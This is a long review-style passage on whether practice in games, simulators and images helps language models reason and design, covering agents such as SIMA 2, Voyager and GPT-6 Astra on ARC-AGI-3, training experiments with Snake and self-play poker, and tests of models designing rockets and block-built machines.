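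AdA shows that a system can learn to run useful experiments just by acting, without any text. Lampinen and colleagues' agent learned a similar ability by imitating recorded experiments, so acting is not the only way to learn it. Both agents worked within a fixed set of possible experiments. AdA could discover which two shapes combine to make a third, but no shape in its world could break from being too thin, and the team did not test it outside XLand.

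In the same period, DeepMind also trained a single network, Gato, on many unrelated tasks, as Scott Reed and colleagues described in *A Generalist Agent* (2022). Gato learned mostly by imitating recorded behaviour in hundreds of tasks, including Atari games, simulated control problems and stacking blocks with a robot arm, and it also trained on text and captioned images. To test whether the tasks helped each other, the researchers held back four of them and later gave the network a small number of demonstrations. The earlier training helped with some of these, such as balancing a simulated pole, but not with the Atari game *Boxing*, where a network trained from scratch did at least as well. One likely reason is that Atari games look so different from one another that a network can't easily apply what it learned in one to another.

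Most later attempts at a general game-playing agent start from a pretrained language model instead of an untrained network. Google DeepMind's own *SIMA 2* (2025) gives as the reason that agents trained from scratch largely failed outside the settings in which they had trained.

### Language models that play

In 2024 Weiyu Ma and colleagues connected language models to StarCraft II through a program called TextStarCraft II. The program summarizes the state of the game in text, the model replies with general orders, and the program carries them out. Their models could beat the game's built-in opponent at the Harder level. AlphaStar's imitation network, before any reinforcement learning, had beaten the stronger Elite level in 96% of games with one of the races.

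*Orak* (2025), a benchmark of several video games, pauses StarCraft II while the model thinks, which removes one of the game's main difficulties. Llama-3.2-3B, a small text-only model, still won none of its matches and mostly repeated simple actions such as scouting and mining. GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model also trained on images and sound, planned well. The models differ in too many ways to tell how much of this gap is due to size and how much to training data.

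According to *TacticCraft* (2025), most systems of this kind handle either overall strategy or isolated fights. *JEV-Star* (2026) uses a language model for planning and aims to make control faster and cheaper. So far, reading about StarCraft seems to let a model make sensible plans without practice, but it doesn't seem to provide the precise control that AlphaStar learned from millions of games.

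*Voyager* (Guanzhi Wang and colleagues, 2023) avoids such control by having GPT-4 write programs. It plays Minecraft, a game in which players dig up materials and make tools from them. GPT-4 proposes a task that suits what the agent already has, then writes a short program for it from ready-made commands for walking, mining and crafting. The game returns error messages and the new state, and GPT-4 corrects the program until GPT-4, prompted separately, confirms that the task is complete. Voyager saves each successful program and reuses it in later ones, without changing GPT-4's parameters.

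In a new Minecraft world, Voyager could use its saved programs to make advanced items, such as a diamond pickaxe, that earlier language-model agents failed to make. Its plans are programs, so anyone can read them. Like an engineer, it uses the reason for a failure to decide what to change. But Minecraft is one of the most documented games, so GPT-4 had presumably read how to make a pickaxe. Minecraft recipes also work every time, whereas a real blacksmith with the right materials can still make a bad tool.

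### SIMA 2 and games it had not seen

SIMA 2 plays games as a person does, by looking at the screen and using a keyboard and mouse. Google DeepMind built it from Gemini Flash-Lite, a small model pretrained on text, images and other media. DeepMind trained it to imitate people playing a range of three-dimensional games and research simulations, then used reinforcement learning on tasks that a program could check. The training also included some of Gemini's original training data, to preserve its other abilities.

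In the ten environments where it trained, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as SIMA 1, an earlier agent without a Gemini model, and came close to experienced human players. SIMA 2 also attempted tasks in two games that were absent from its game training, Minecraft and ASKA. ASKA is a game about building a Viking village, and much less has been written about it because it came out in 2024. SIMA 2's success rate was more than ten percentage points higher than SIMA 1's in both games. In Minecraft, SIMA 2 succeeded at least once in 26 of 50 types of task, while SIMA 1 did so in only two, harvesting dirt and fighting a spider.

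The tests were hard for people too. On their first attempts, players new to both games completed roughly 19% of a sample of the Minecraft tasks and 32% of a sample of the ASKA tasks. The team warns against comparing these figures closely with SIMA 2's, because people more often ran out of time, while the agent more often explored badly. People also improved so quickly that after two or three tasks they no longer counted as beginners.

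Gemini could hardly play without the game training. Across the ten training environments, Flash-Lite succeeded in 3.2% of tasks and the larger Gemini Pro in 7.0%, even though the team had worked on the prompts. The team concludes that pretraining on language and images does not by itself produce competent action. That is true when a model acts through a keyboard and mouse and must steer towards a tree and click at the right moment, but Voyager shows that a pretrained model can do much better when somebody else's program handles the movements. An AI that designs molecules would work more like Voyager, since it would not have to move the atoms itself.

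SIMA 1 had practised in many of the same games but had learned language only from the instructions in its training data. It could not recognise a campfire in ASKA, even though it had dealt with campfires in other games. Gemini's broad training probably explains much of the difference, although the team also changed the training data and added reinforcement learning.

SIMA 2 can describe what it is doing. While looking for a campfire in ASKA, it reported that it would look around, then that it could see a possible campfire, and finally that it had found one. When told to go to the house coloured like a ripe tomato, it worked out in its written reasoning that this meant the red house, and went there. The written reasoning seems to have helped, since the instruction didn't mention red.

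Recordings of human players contain little of their reasoning, so the team had Gemini Pro write reasoning and dialogue to fit a small set of recordings, and trained SIMA 2 on the results. SIMA 2's explanations may therefore be fluent without giving the real causes of its actions. This problem doesn't arise with AlphaStar, which outputs only commands and can't explain them.

The game training also made SIMA 2 worse than the original Gemini model at other tasks. Its scores fell by 8.4% in programming, 15.4% in competition mathematics and 19.5% on difficult science questions. The team considers these losses modest, which is reasonable for an agent meant to play games. But losing nearly a fifth on science questions is a bad sign for anyone hoping that practice in games will produce a molecular engineer. The result doesn't show that games must have this effect, since a larger model or a different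 mixture of data might have lost less.

SIMA 2 then learned more of ASKA without further human demonstrations. One Gemini model suggested tasks, SIMA 2 attempted them, and another Gemini model scored videos of the attempts from 0 to 100. The agent at first succeeded at fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. After several rounds of training, it passed the success threshold of 50 on all of them, and its average score was higher than that of experienced human players. In a separate trial, it learned to use the game's unfamiliar crafting menu and built a shelter within an hour. Experience thus added to what the model had learned from people, but this method works only if the scoring model can recognise success. Whether a shelter is standing can be judged from a video, but it would be harder to tell whether a molecular bearing will last.

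### Games without instructions

Minecraft and ASKA still resemble other games, and the developers of these models can't be sure what their pretraining data included. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that tests AI systems on unfamiliar puzzles, designed the benchmark *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) to reduce this problem. It consists of 135 small games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. A player has a few keys and an undo button, and can sometimes click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and rely only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and bouncing. The foundation kept 110 of the games private and deliberately made them different from the 25 public ones.

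When the foundation says that people can solve all of the games, it means that ten members of the public tried each game and at least two of them completed every level, which was the condition for accepting it. An AI system's score depends on how efficiently it plays. If a good human player needs h actions to complete a level and the system needs a, the system scores (h/a)² for that level, up to a limit slightly above 1. A system that takes twice as many actions gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, so with five scored levels, a system that solved only the first level of every game, as efficiently as a good human player, would score 6.7% overall.

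When the benchmark came out in March 2026, no leading model came close to even that. In the foundation's revised figures from April, Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.50%. By July, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported 30.2% for Anthropic's newer model. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness (a harness is the software that connects a model to a test), according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra reached 99.9% with another harness, which preserves the model's private reasoning between actions and summarises long histories.

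The large effect of the harness suggests that some of the early failures were due to memory, as OpenAI argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol had been losing its private reasoning after every move, so it had to work out the game again each time. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old moves instead of deleting them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. ARC Prize replied that it leaves out companies' own settings to keep comparisons fair (The Decoder, *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*), but it now publishes results both with and without them. Memory can't be the whole explanation, because Astra also did far better than earlier models under the Standard harness.

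In its notes, Astra recorded the positions of objects, the rules it had worked out and the moves it planned, using a compact notation of its own. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote programs that modelled the guards' patrols in a maze game, and another that compared its predictions with what happened. This fits the definition of a world model well, and Astra built these models while playing games it had apparently never seen. With the harness that kept its reasoning, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Yudkowsky had said that a nanosystem designer must be able to predict the results of actions it has never tried, which Astra can now do in small worlds with simple rules.

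AlphaStar needed years of play to master one game, while Astra often works out a new one in fewer moves than a person. Astra's training began with prediction, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says that the model combines work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. So the model that has most clearly succeeded at learning unfamiliar games learned from human records before it learned from scores. That is evidence against the view that agents trained only in games must be the first to gain this flexibility, but it doesn't show that text was enough. *ARC-AGI-3* notes that language models without extra reasoning during the test still did poorly on the foundation's first benchmark, a set of simple grid puzzles.

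The scores also can't show which part of Astra's training made the difference. OpenAI hasn't published the full list of environments in which Astra practised, and they may have included many puzzle games. The foundation already suspects that developers, deliberately or not, trained models on huge numbers of puzzles similar to those in its two earlier benchmarks. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's own number code for colours, although the prompt had mentioned neither the benchmark nor the code. The private games differ from the public ones, which makes this kind of preparation harder but doesn't rule it out. To find out whether practice in games made the difference, somebody would have to train the same model with and without it, then test both versions.

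The games are also much easier than engineering. ARC Prize says they have fixed rules and clear goals, and do not represent the complexity of the real world. An action always has the same effect in the same situation, so one careful test can show what a key does. Each game is also known to be solvable, because at least two ordinary people solved it on their first try, whereas someone designing a molecular bearing doesn't know whether the chosen design can work at all.

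## Experiments that add games, simulators or images to a language model's training

Nobody outside OpenAI can retrain GPT-6 Astra without its practice environments to measure their effect, but researchers can run this kind of experiment on small models whose parameters are public. They test a model, add one kind of training and test it again. Apart from chance, any change in the scores comes from the added training, but not necessarily from the part they meant to study. For example, a model that practises a game also practises following instructions and writing long answers, and either could raise its score in mathematics.

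### Episodes from a simulated household

In *Language Models Meet World Models* (2023), Xiang, Tao and colleagues suspected that text-only models make simple mistakes about objects because they have never moved around or handled anything. To supply that experience, they used VirtualHome, a simulator in which characters do housework by following commands such as grabbing an apple.

The researchers collected this experience in two ways. First, they gave a search program a goal, such as having a fork and a plate on the table, and let it try sequences of actions. The program earned 2 points for achieving part of the goal and lost 0.1 for every step, so it avoided pointless actions. Second, they had characters act at random while the simulator recorded where every object went. They turned the results of both into written exercises for a language model, which had to write a plan for an activity,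 name an activity from its plan, count the objects in a place, or list the rooms an object had passed through.

A model that trains on a narrow set of exercises can lose abilities it had before. Xiang and colleagues limited this by minimising

L + λ Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²,

where L is the error on the exercises, θᵢ* is the original value of parameter i and θᵢ is its new value. Fᵢ estimates how much the parameter matters for predicting ordinary text, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Parameters that matter a lot therefore stay close to their original values, while the others can change more freely.

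The researchers fine-tuned four text-only models with between 1.3 and 13 billion parameters. The 6-billion-parameter GPT-J improved from 30% to 67% at counting objects and from 34 to 99 out of 100 at tracking them. ChatGPT, a much larger model, scored 60 at tracking. GPT-J's average error on ordinary text rose only from 1.24 to 1.26.

Xiang and colleagues retrained the smallest model, GPT-Neo, several times, leaving out one type of exercise each time, to see which exercises had produced the gains. Training on all four types had raised its tracking score from 31 to 86. Without the tracking exercises the score was 30, so the other three types had not improved its tracking. Its scores for writing plans and naming activities also fell below their original levels without the matching exercises, but it counted slightly better without the counting exercises than with them.

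If training in the household had given the model a general understanding of objects, leaving out one type of exercise should have hurt its performance less. Some of the training did transfer to tests in a different form. GPT-Neo and GPT-J improved on seven of eight sets of questions from bAbI, a collection of very short stories in which people pick things up and walk between rooms, but these stories closely resemble the tracking exercises.

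The language models also never acted in the household. They read exercises based on what other programs had done there, much as the agent of Lampinen and colleagues learned from an expert's records. A simple program with no physics could write stories about Tom carrying an apple to the living room. To find out whether the simulator contributed anything, researchers would have to train a second model on such invented stories and compare the two.

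### Snake, rotated objects and mathematics

Later studies replaced written records with reinforcement learning. In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) started with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model already trained on text and images. They trained it on two simple games, then tested it on mathematics and other visual questions.

The first game was a two-player version of Snake on a board of 10 by 10 squares. Each player steers a snake towards apples and loses by hitting a wall or a snake. The model trained on about 36,000 positions saved from games that a separate program played, rather than playing whole games itself. For each position, it had to reason in writing, then name the best move and the moves that would kill its snake. It received 1 point for a correct answer and 0.1 for putting the answer in the required form. In the second game, Rotation, the model saw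 two pictures of an object and had to say whether the object had been turned by 90 or 180 degrees.

The prompt for Snake gave all positions as coordinates and included an instruction to find the nearest apple by adding the horizontal and vertical distances. If the snake's head is at (4, 4), an apple at (6, 5) is 2 + 1 = 3 steps away and one at (1, 3) is 3 + 1 = 4 steps away. This arithmetic is easy, and questions about graphs require the same kind.

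After training on both games, the model's average on three sets of mathematics questions with pictures rose from 47.7% to 50.6%. Its geometry average rose from 44.8% to 57.1%, and its average on college examination questions rose from 45.7% to 47.7%. It gained most on arithmetic about scenes of simple three-dimensional objects, where its score rose from 54.9% to 81.7%. Its scores on general vision tests hardly changed.

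Xie and colleagues also trained several versions on Snake alone, which helps to separate the possible causes. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Training added | Mathematics | Object scenes | Geometry |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7 | 54.9 | 44.8 |
| Snake, reinforcement learning | 49.4 | 82.6 | 55.0 |
| Same, but with random moves as the "correct" answers | 47.5 | 55.4 | 47.5 |
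| Same, but with the board described only in text | 48.5 | 80.1 | 50.3 |
| Snake, imitating the correct answers | 38.0 | 71.5 | 32.1 |

The version with random answers was trained on the same boards in the same format, but gained very little. This is good evidence that practising the format was not enough, and that the model had to learn something about choosing moves. Most of the gain also appeared when the training included no pictures of the board, so the model's answers about images improved mainly through something other than visual practice.

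Longer answers are harder to rule out as an explanation for the gain. Xie and colleagues measured how four choices in the training design affected the length of the model's reasoning, and each choice that improved its scores also made it write more. They take the extra length as a sign of better thinking, but the original model may have known how to count blocks and answered too quickly, in which case the game taught it to work step by step. Three other models in the comparison support this explanation. Other groups had trained them on mathematical and similar questions, starting from the same Qwen model, and they scored between 79% and 84% on the object scenes, so the gain of almost 28 points isn't specific to games.

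Some of the improvement seems to depend on the game. Training on Snake helped more with questions about coordinates and algebraic expressions, while training on Rotation helped more with angles and lengths. A general habit of writing longer answers would not obviously produce that pattern, though the prompts might. Xie and colleagues emphasise that the model saw no equations or worked solutions during its game training, but their prompts for Rotation included hints with a rotation matrix, polar coordinates and small worked examples, so the model practised some school geometry along with the game. One example mislabels the anticlockwise rotation from (3, 1) to (−1, 3) as clockwise.

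Xie and colleagues also report that their model, trained on games, beat MM-Eureka, a version of the same Qwen model trained on mathematics, by 28.7 points in geometry. Nearly all of that lead comes from one test, on which MM-Eureka scored 3.8% and the original Qwen model scored 45.6%. Training on mathematics is unlikely to have made the model so much worse at geometry, and the scoring program may have failed to read its answers. On the other geometry test, MM-Eureka did slightly better than the model trained on games. In general mathematics the two were almost level, at 50.1% and 50.6%, which is a respectable result for training on Snake and rotated objects.

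Imitation made the model considerably worse at mathematics and geometry, even though the training positions were the same. The correct answers consisted only of moves, so the model may have learned to name a move without reasoning first. This could partly explain why SIMA 2, which learned largely by imitating human players, lost ability in mathematics and science while the model trained on Snake did not, but the two systems differ in too many other ways to be sure.

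### Three games played against itself

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had language models play complete games against copies of themselves. The games were noughts and crosses, a simple negotiation game and Kuhn poker, which has three cards and a single round of betting. The models played entirely in text and wrote out their reasoning before each move.

The size of each adjustment depends on R − b, the final score minus the expected score. One network plays both sides, which may have unequal chances of winning, so Liu and colleagues kept a separate b for each role in each game. Suppose a win in noughts and crosses counts as 1, and the first player averages 0.4 and the second −0.4. A win then strengthens the first player's choices by 0.6 and the second player's by 1.4, because the second player's win was less expected. When the researchers dropped this correction, the model gradually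 stopped writing any reasoning, and its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%.

They tested five models on eight sets of questions: six in mathematics, one in graduate-level science and one covering many academic subjects. For comparison, they trained each model to imitate 25,000 games that a larger model, Qwen3-32B, had won. The table gives the average scores in per cent.

| Starting model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
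|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The first three are base models, which have not yet had the usual training in following instructions and answering questions. They gained between 8 and 10.5 points. The last two, which had already had that training, gained 2.0 and 1.4. Much of the base models' gain may therefore have come from learning to answer questions properly, which developers normally teach in other ways.

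The game results support the same conclusion. The base model won 17.5% of its noughts and crosses games against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, while a program that moved at random won 24.5%. A model that plays worse than chance has probably failed to give legal moves or follow the instructions. The ordinary instruction-trained version, without self-play, averaged a 57.6% win rate across six games, close to the 59.5% for the version trained by self-play.

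But format can't explain all of the improvement. When Liu and colleagues replaced self-play with a fixed opponent, the model practised the same games in the same format but gained less on the academic questions. Its win rate against one opponent rose from 0 to 62.5%, presumably because it learned to exploit that opponent's weaknesses. Playing an opponent that keeps improving seems to teach the model something more useful.

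Liu and colleagues looked for reasoning habits that the model had carried from the games into mathematics, using another language model, GPT-4.1, to label them. One habit was considering each case separately. For example, a poker player holding the jack, the lowest card, might reason that calling a bet is certain to lose two chips, while folding loses only one. Late in training, the model did this in 72% of the games and 71% of the mathematics solutions. It calculated an expected value in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions.

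Some habits probably carried over, but how often a habit appears does not show that it led to correct answers. In the solution that illustrates expected values, the model averages a sum of products over all arrangements of six numbers by multiplying the average values as though the numbers were independent. That is not generally valid when each number can be used only once, because choosing one changes which numbers are left.

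Training on simple games raised scores by ten points in a base model and by one or two points in the instruction-trained models. The smaller gains are a better guide to what such games might add to a leading system, because leading systems have had far more ordinary training than the base model. Harder or more varied games could add more. Liu and colleagues say it is an open question whether their method would work in complex environments such as Minecraft or a realistic robot simulator.

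### From pictures back to text

Researchers can also test whether training on images improves a model's answers to written questions. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report, describes a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI pretrained on text and images together, then trained with reinforcement learning on tasks of both kinds. After the reinforcement learning on visual tasks, the model's scores rose by about two percentage points on each of two written tests, MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects, and GPQA-Diamond, which contains difficult science questions.

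This is a small gain from a high starting level. GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, so two points is about four more correct answers. The comparison doesn't show that the pictures caused the gain, because the same amount of extra training on written problems might have helped as much. It does suggest that visual training doesn't have to damage a model's knowledge of science, although SIMA 2's game training apparently did.

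Moonshot also found an effect in the other direction. When it fine-tuned the model on worked examples before reinforcement learning, the model generalised better if the examples were all text than if they included human-designed examples of visual work. The company thinks that pretraining had already connected words with images so well that skills learned in text carried over to pictures. The text-only version of Snake suggests a similar connection, since training on it improved a model's answers about pictures. Both models had already trained on large numbers of images, so neither result concerns a text-only language model.

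### What the web teaches a robot

Robotics allows the opposite experiment, adding knowledge from the web to a system that learns by moving. Google DeepMind did this in 2023 with RT-2, by taking models pretrained on web text and images and training them further on recordings of people steering a robot arm. To let a language model control the arm, the researchers divided each direction of movement into small steps and numbered them, so the model could output a movement the same way it outputs a sentence.

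On tasks like those in the robot recordings, RT-2 did about as well as an earlier system that lacked this pretraining, but it did much better with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and surroundings. It could also follow instructions that depended on facts absent from the recordings. In one demonstration, it chose a rock when asked for something that could serve as a hammer.

But RT-2's developers reported that the web data gave it no new movements, only new ways to use the skills shown in the recordings. It could infer from online text and images that a rock is hard and heavy, for example, but this did not teach it how to swing one.

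The American company Physical Intelligence found something similar in 2025 with π0.5, a robot model it tested in homes new to the robot. The company trained it on web data and recordings from several kinds of robot. Without the web data, the robot had particular trouble picking out kinds of objects missing from the recordings. Recordings from other robots and other rooms mattered more for carrying out the movements.

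These results show more clearly than the game experiments which training data supplied which ability. The robots learned what objects are and what they are for from text and pictures, and learned to handle them from records of handling. For a molecular designer, choosing a suitable material for a bearing would be more like choosing the rock, and assembling the bearing more like swinging it. Predicting whether the shaft will turn is not much like either task, and none of the robots had to do anything comparable.

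### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or selects them

The studies of Snake and self-play raise a more general problem. A model that solves more problems after reinforcement learning may have gained an ability, or it may now use more reliably an ability that it had already. Researchers try to distinguish these by giving the model many attempts at each problem. The measure *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent,

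pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose a test has two problems. Before reinforcement learning, a model solves the first in 50% of its attempts and the second in 5%. Afterwards it solves the first in 95% and never solves the second. With one attempt at each problem, its average rises from 27.5% to 47.5%. With 100 attempts at each, the original model solves the second problem at least once with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4%, so its average is 99.7%. The trained model's average can't exceed 50%, however many attempts it gets. Training has made the model more reliable on the first problem but reduced the range of problems it can solve.

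Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check usually doesn't teach language models new ways of reasoning. They found that the original model could already produce the lines of reasoning that the trained model used, and that the range of problems the model could solve often narrowed as training went on. Six common methods of reinforcement learning gave similar results. *Distillation*, in which a model learns from the answers of a stronger one, could add ways of reasoning that the original model lacked.

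The model trained on Snake and Rotation fits this view. Xie and colleagues compared it on mathematics questions with the original Qwen model and with MM-Eureka, the version trained on mathematics. As the number of attempts increased, the original eventually overtook both. By this measure, practice in games made the model more likely to find answers that the original could already find.

One correct answer in k attempts is weaker evidence of the original model's ability when k is large. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that guesses at random has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten attempts. On other questions, a model may reach the right number through faulty reasoning. And any language model gives a tiny probability to almost every text, so with enough attempts it would produce a design for a nanosystem.

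In engineering, a model's usefulness depends on how many of its attempts somebody can check. A model that proposes a working bearing once in a million attempts needs about 693,000 attempts for an even chance of producing one. If reinforcement learning raises the rate to one in a hundred, 69 attempts are enough. Yue and colleagues could be right that the ability was there from the start, but only the trained model would be useful to a laboratory that can simulate a few hundred designs a week.

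Researchers at Nvidia reached the opposite conclusion in 2025 with ProRL, short for prolonged reinforcement learning. They trained a small reasoning model for much longer than usual and on a wider range of tasks, including logic puzzles. They penalised the model for moving too far from a reference copy of itself, and periodically replaced that copy with a newer one so that the model could keep improving. They reported that the trained model solved some problems that the original failed on every attempt. The gains were largest in areas where the original had been weak. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reaches the same conclusion as the Nvidia researchers.

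The two positions are compatible to some extent. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model sometimes does, which is why the embodied agents in *ERA* needed examples before they could learn. But suppose a solution requires two unusual ideas, each of which the model produces once in a thousand attempts. The two would appear together once in a million attempts, which might never happen in a training run of ordinary length. If training on easier problems rewards the first idea until the model uses it regularly, the combination becomes about a thousand times more likely. A long run through problems of increasing difficulty could therefore reach solutions that the original model would practically never find, while a short run on a fixed set of problems mostly makes the model more reliable.

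This depends on having problems that reward a model for each of the ideas separately, and whose answers can all be checked. Puzzles and mathematics provide many such problems, but it is unclear which easier problems would lead a model towards the new concepts that Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to need.

### The missing engineering test

None of these experiments tested whether the added training made a model better at designing a physical device. The closest test in the Snake study was MMMU, a set of college exam questions with pictures, covering six subject areas, including technology and engineering. The model's overall score on the main version of MMMU rose from 54.3% to 58.0%, but an exam mostly tests whether a model knows existing mechanisms. The household exercises tested whether a model could keep track of objects that people move but don't alter. RT-2 chose an object to use as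 a hammer from those in front of it, but did not have to shape one. No model proposed a design, received a measurement of how it failed and produced a better one.

Mathematics scores are a poor substitute for tests of design ability. A mathematics problem is finished once it has an exact answer, but a design can satisfy every equation its designer thought of and still fail because the calculation left out a force. Playing poker could make a model better at case analysis in both mathematics and design, but the model would still need to know which cases can occur in the machine.

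The missing test would give the same design problems to a model from before its game training and the one from after it, let both try again after seeing a simulator's results, and compare how quickly their designs improve. This would not be very expensive, at least for small models. Each of the longer self-play runs took eight high-end processors a little over a day, and Liu and colleagues have published their code. Researchers have already used reinforcement learning to train language models to design rockets and simple machines, but those experiments don't test whether practice at anything other than design would help.

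## Language models tested on engineering design

In the closest existing tests, a language model writes a complete design as text, and a program simulates the designed object and scores what the object does. In some versions, the model then reads a report of the result and tries again. A good first attempt depends on knowing mechanisms and predicting what an untried design will do. To improve on it, the model has to use each failure to choose what to try next.

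### Rockets

Simonds (2025) used RocketPy in *LLMs for Engineering*. RocketPy is a program that computes a rocket's flight from its motor, shape, weight and parachutes. A language model designs a rocket by filling in a form with 28 entries, such as body length, number of fins and launch angle. The model picks the motor and materials from lists of commercial products. Simonds added checks that reject impossible shapes and a module that calculates whether the rocket would break in flight.

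In the altitude task, the rocket should rise to exactly 3,048 metres (10,000 feet), the target in a student competition. Its score out of 100 is

50A + 10S + 10D + 15C + 15L.

A is 1 if the rocket's greatest height matches the target and falls towards 0 as the difference grows. S is 1 if the rocket survives and 0 if it breaks. D, C and L also range from 0 to 1, and are higher for a smaller sideways drift, a lower cost and a gentler landing. For example, a rocket scores 45 + 10 + 5 + 3 + 9 = 72 if it reaches 90% of the target height, survives, drifts half the distance at which D becomes zero, costs $800 and lands at 10 metres per second. In the landing task, the rocket must land at a point 5.65 kilometres from the launch site, and accuracy counts for 75% of the score.

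Simonds gave both tasks to four language models. DeepSeek-V3 had trained on text, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o1 and GPT-4o had also trained on images. The prompt contained the parts lists, the wind conditions, the scoring code and one example of a valid design. For comparison, a person with several years' experience in university rocket competitions made ten attempts through the same interface.

| | Altitude, one try | Altitude, best of ten | Altitude, with feedback | Landing, one try | Landing, best of ten | Landing, with feedback |
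|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.1 | 69.7 | 74.8 | 28.5 | 56.6 | about 69 |
| o1 | 60.6 | 68.3 | about 69 | 31.2 | 60.1 | 71.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 57.4 | 63.3 | 66.7 | 29.3 | 50.7 | about 45 |
| GPT-4o | 43.6 | 56.5 | about 57 | 15.3 | – | below 23 |
| Human expert | 44.3 | – | 76.6 | 46 | – | 91.6 |

The "one try" score is the average of ten separate designs for the models and the first attempt for the person. The columns with feedback show roughly the best score from a series of about ten designs, each made after seeing the results of all the earlier ones.

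Three of the models designed better rockets for the altitude task than the person did at first. They had evidently learned something useful about rockets from general training, although the example in the prompt must have helped. But the person improved faster and reached 76.6 on the fifth attempt. Claude came within a point of that when Simonds allowed it 30 attempts, while o1 stopped improving at about 68. In the landing task, where the design must account for the whole flight and the descent by parachute, no model came within 19 points of the person.

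Simonds concludes that the models learned from feedback, because revising a design gave higher scores than picking the best of ten separate attempts. The comparison favours revision, since the revision scores come from the best of three series, or about 30 designs. Even with this advantage, o1 gained almost nothing from feedback in the altitude task, and DeepSeek-V3 seems to have done worse with it in the landing task. The gains of about 12 points for Claude and o1 in the landing task are more convincing.

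Simonds then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small text-only model, by reinforcement learning on the simulator's scores. In the altitude task, the average score of a batch of 64 designs rose from 19 to 76 over 50 rounds of training, and the best design scored 80.0. In the landing task, the average rose from 2 to 94 over 84 rounds. The best rocket scored 95.6 and came down 12 metres from the target.

Both results beat the person's best, but the person had only ten attempts, while the model needed about 3,000 simulations. The model also trained on one fixed description of each task. Simonds doesn't report testing it with a different target or wind, so the model may have learned little about rocket design beyond those two tasks.

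It is also unclear how much the language model contributed to this search. The form already specifies a body, a nose and fins, so most of the work is adjusting numbers, which ordinary optimisation programs do well without any knowledge of rockets. Simonds plausibly argues that reinforcement learning without a pretrained model would have needed far more simulations, but the study didn't include such a program for comparison.

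### Machines made of blocks

A design task leaves more choices to the model when it doesn't specify what kind of machine to build. In *Compositional Machine Design as Program Synthesis with LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested models on such tasks using Besiege, a game in which players build machines from blocks and try them out in simulated physics. The models could use 27 kinds of block, including beams, wheels, hinges, springs, motors and weights. Each machine's motors start on a fixed schedule, so its score depends on how the model built it rather than on how well someone steers it.

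The model describes its machine as a list of steps, each of which attaches a new block to a particular face of an earlier one. With this format, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Llama 4 Scout produced four, three and eight valid machines respectively. When they had to give the coordinates and rotation of every block instead, none of them produced a valid machine in eight attempts each.

In a separate test, the researchers showed the models faulty machines and asked which blocks overlapped. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 42% of the overlapping pairs, no other model found more than 21%, and Claude Opus 4 found 4%. A designer of molecules may likewise need software to calculate the atoms' exact positions from a description of which atoms are joined.

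Most of the study uses several copies of one model. One copy divides the machine into modules, others build them, and another looks for faults. The model then revises the design, at first without simulation and later using the simulator's reports. The table gives average scores for two tasks: throwing a boulder as far as possible, and building a vehicle that travels as far as possible in a set direction.

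| | Throwing, first design | Revised without simulation | Revised with simulation | Movement, first design | Revised without simulation | Revised with simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5 | 8.2 | 15.7 | 27.9 | 17.8 | 30.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 4.2 | 5.4 | 9.1 | 3.0 | 36.2 | 26.6 |
| o3 | 0 | 0 | 5.3 | 29.3 | 20.0 | 28.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 0.8 | 1.6 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 3.9 | 11.8 |
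| Codex 5.5, with images | 1.4 | 1.0 | 5.9 | 44.2 | 21.7 | 48.0 |
| Random changes | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 5.2 | 4.1 | 10.4 |

Simulation clearly helped with throwing. In the movement task, Gemini's and o3's average scores were about the same after revision with simulation, and their revisions without it made their vehicles worse. All these averages leave out invalid machines, and each covers at most eight valid ones. Claude's final average for throwing comes from only two machines, and GPT-5 and Kimi K2 had no valid throwing machines by the end.

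The row for random changes comes from a program that builds valid machines at random, alters them at random and keeps those with the highest scores. In throwing, its best first machine scored 5.7, more than the best first machine from Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 or Codex 5.5 (a newer coding agent from OpenAI), although Zhang and colleagues write that the program stays below the language models' first designs. Its later changes didn't raise that score, whereas most of the models improved once they had reports from the simulator.

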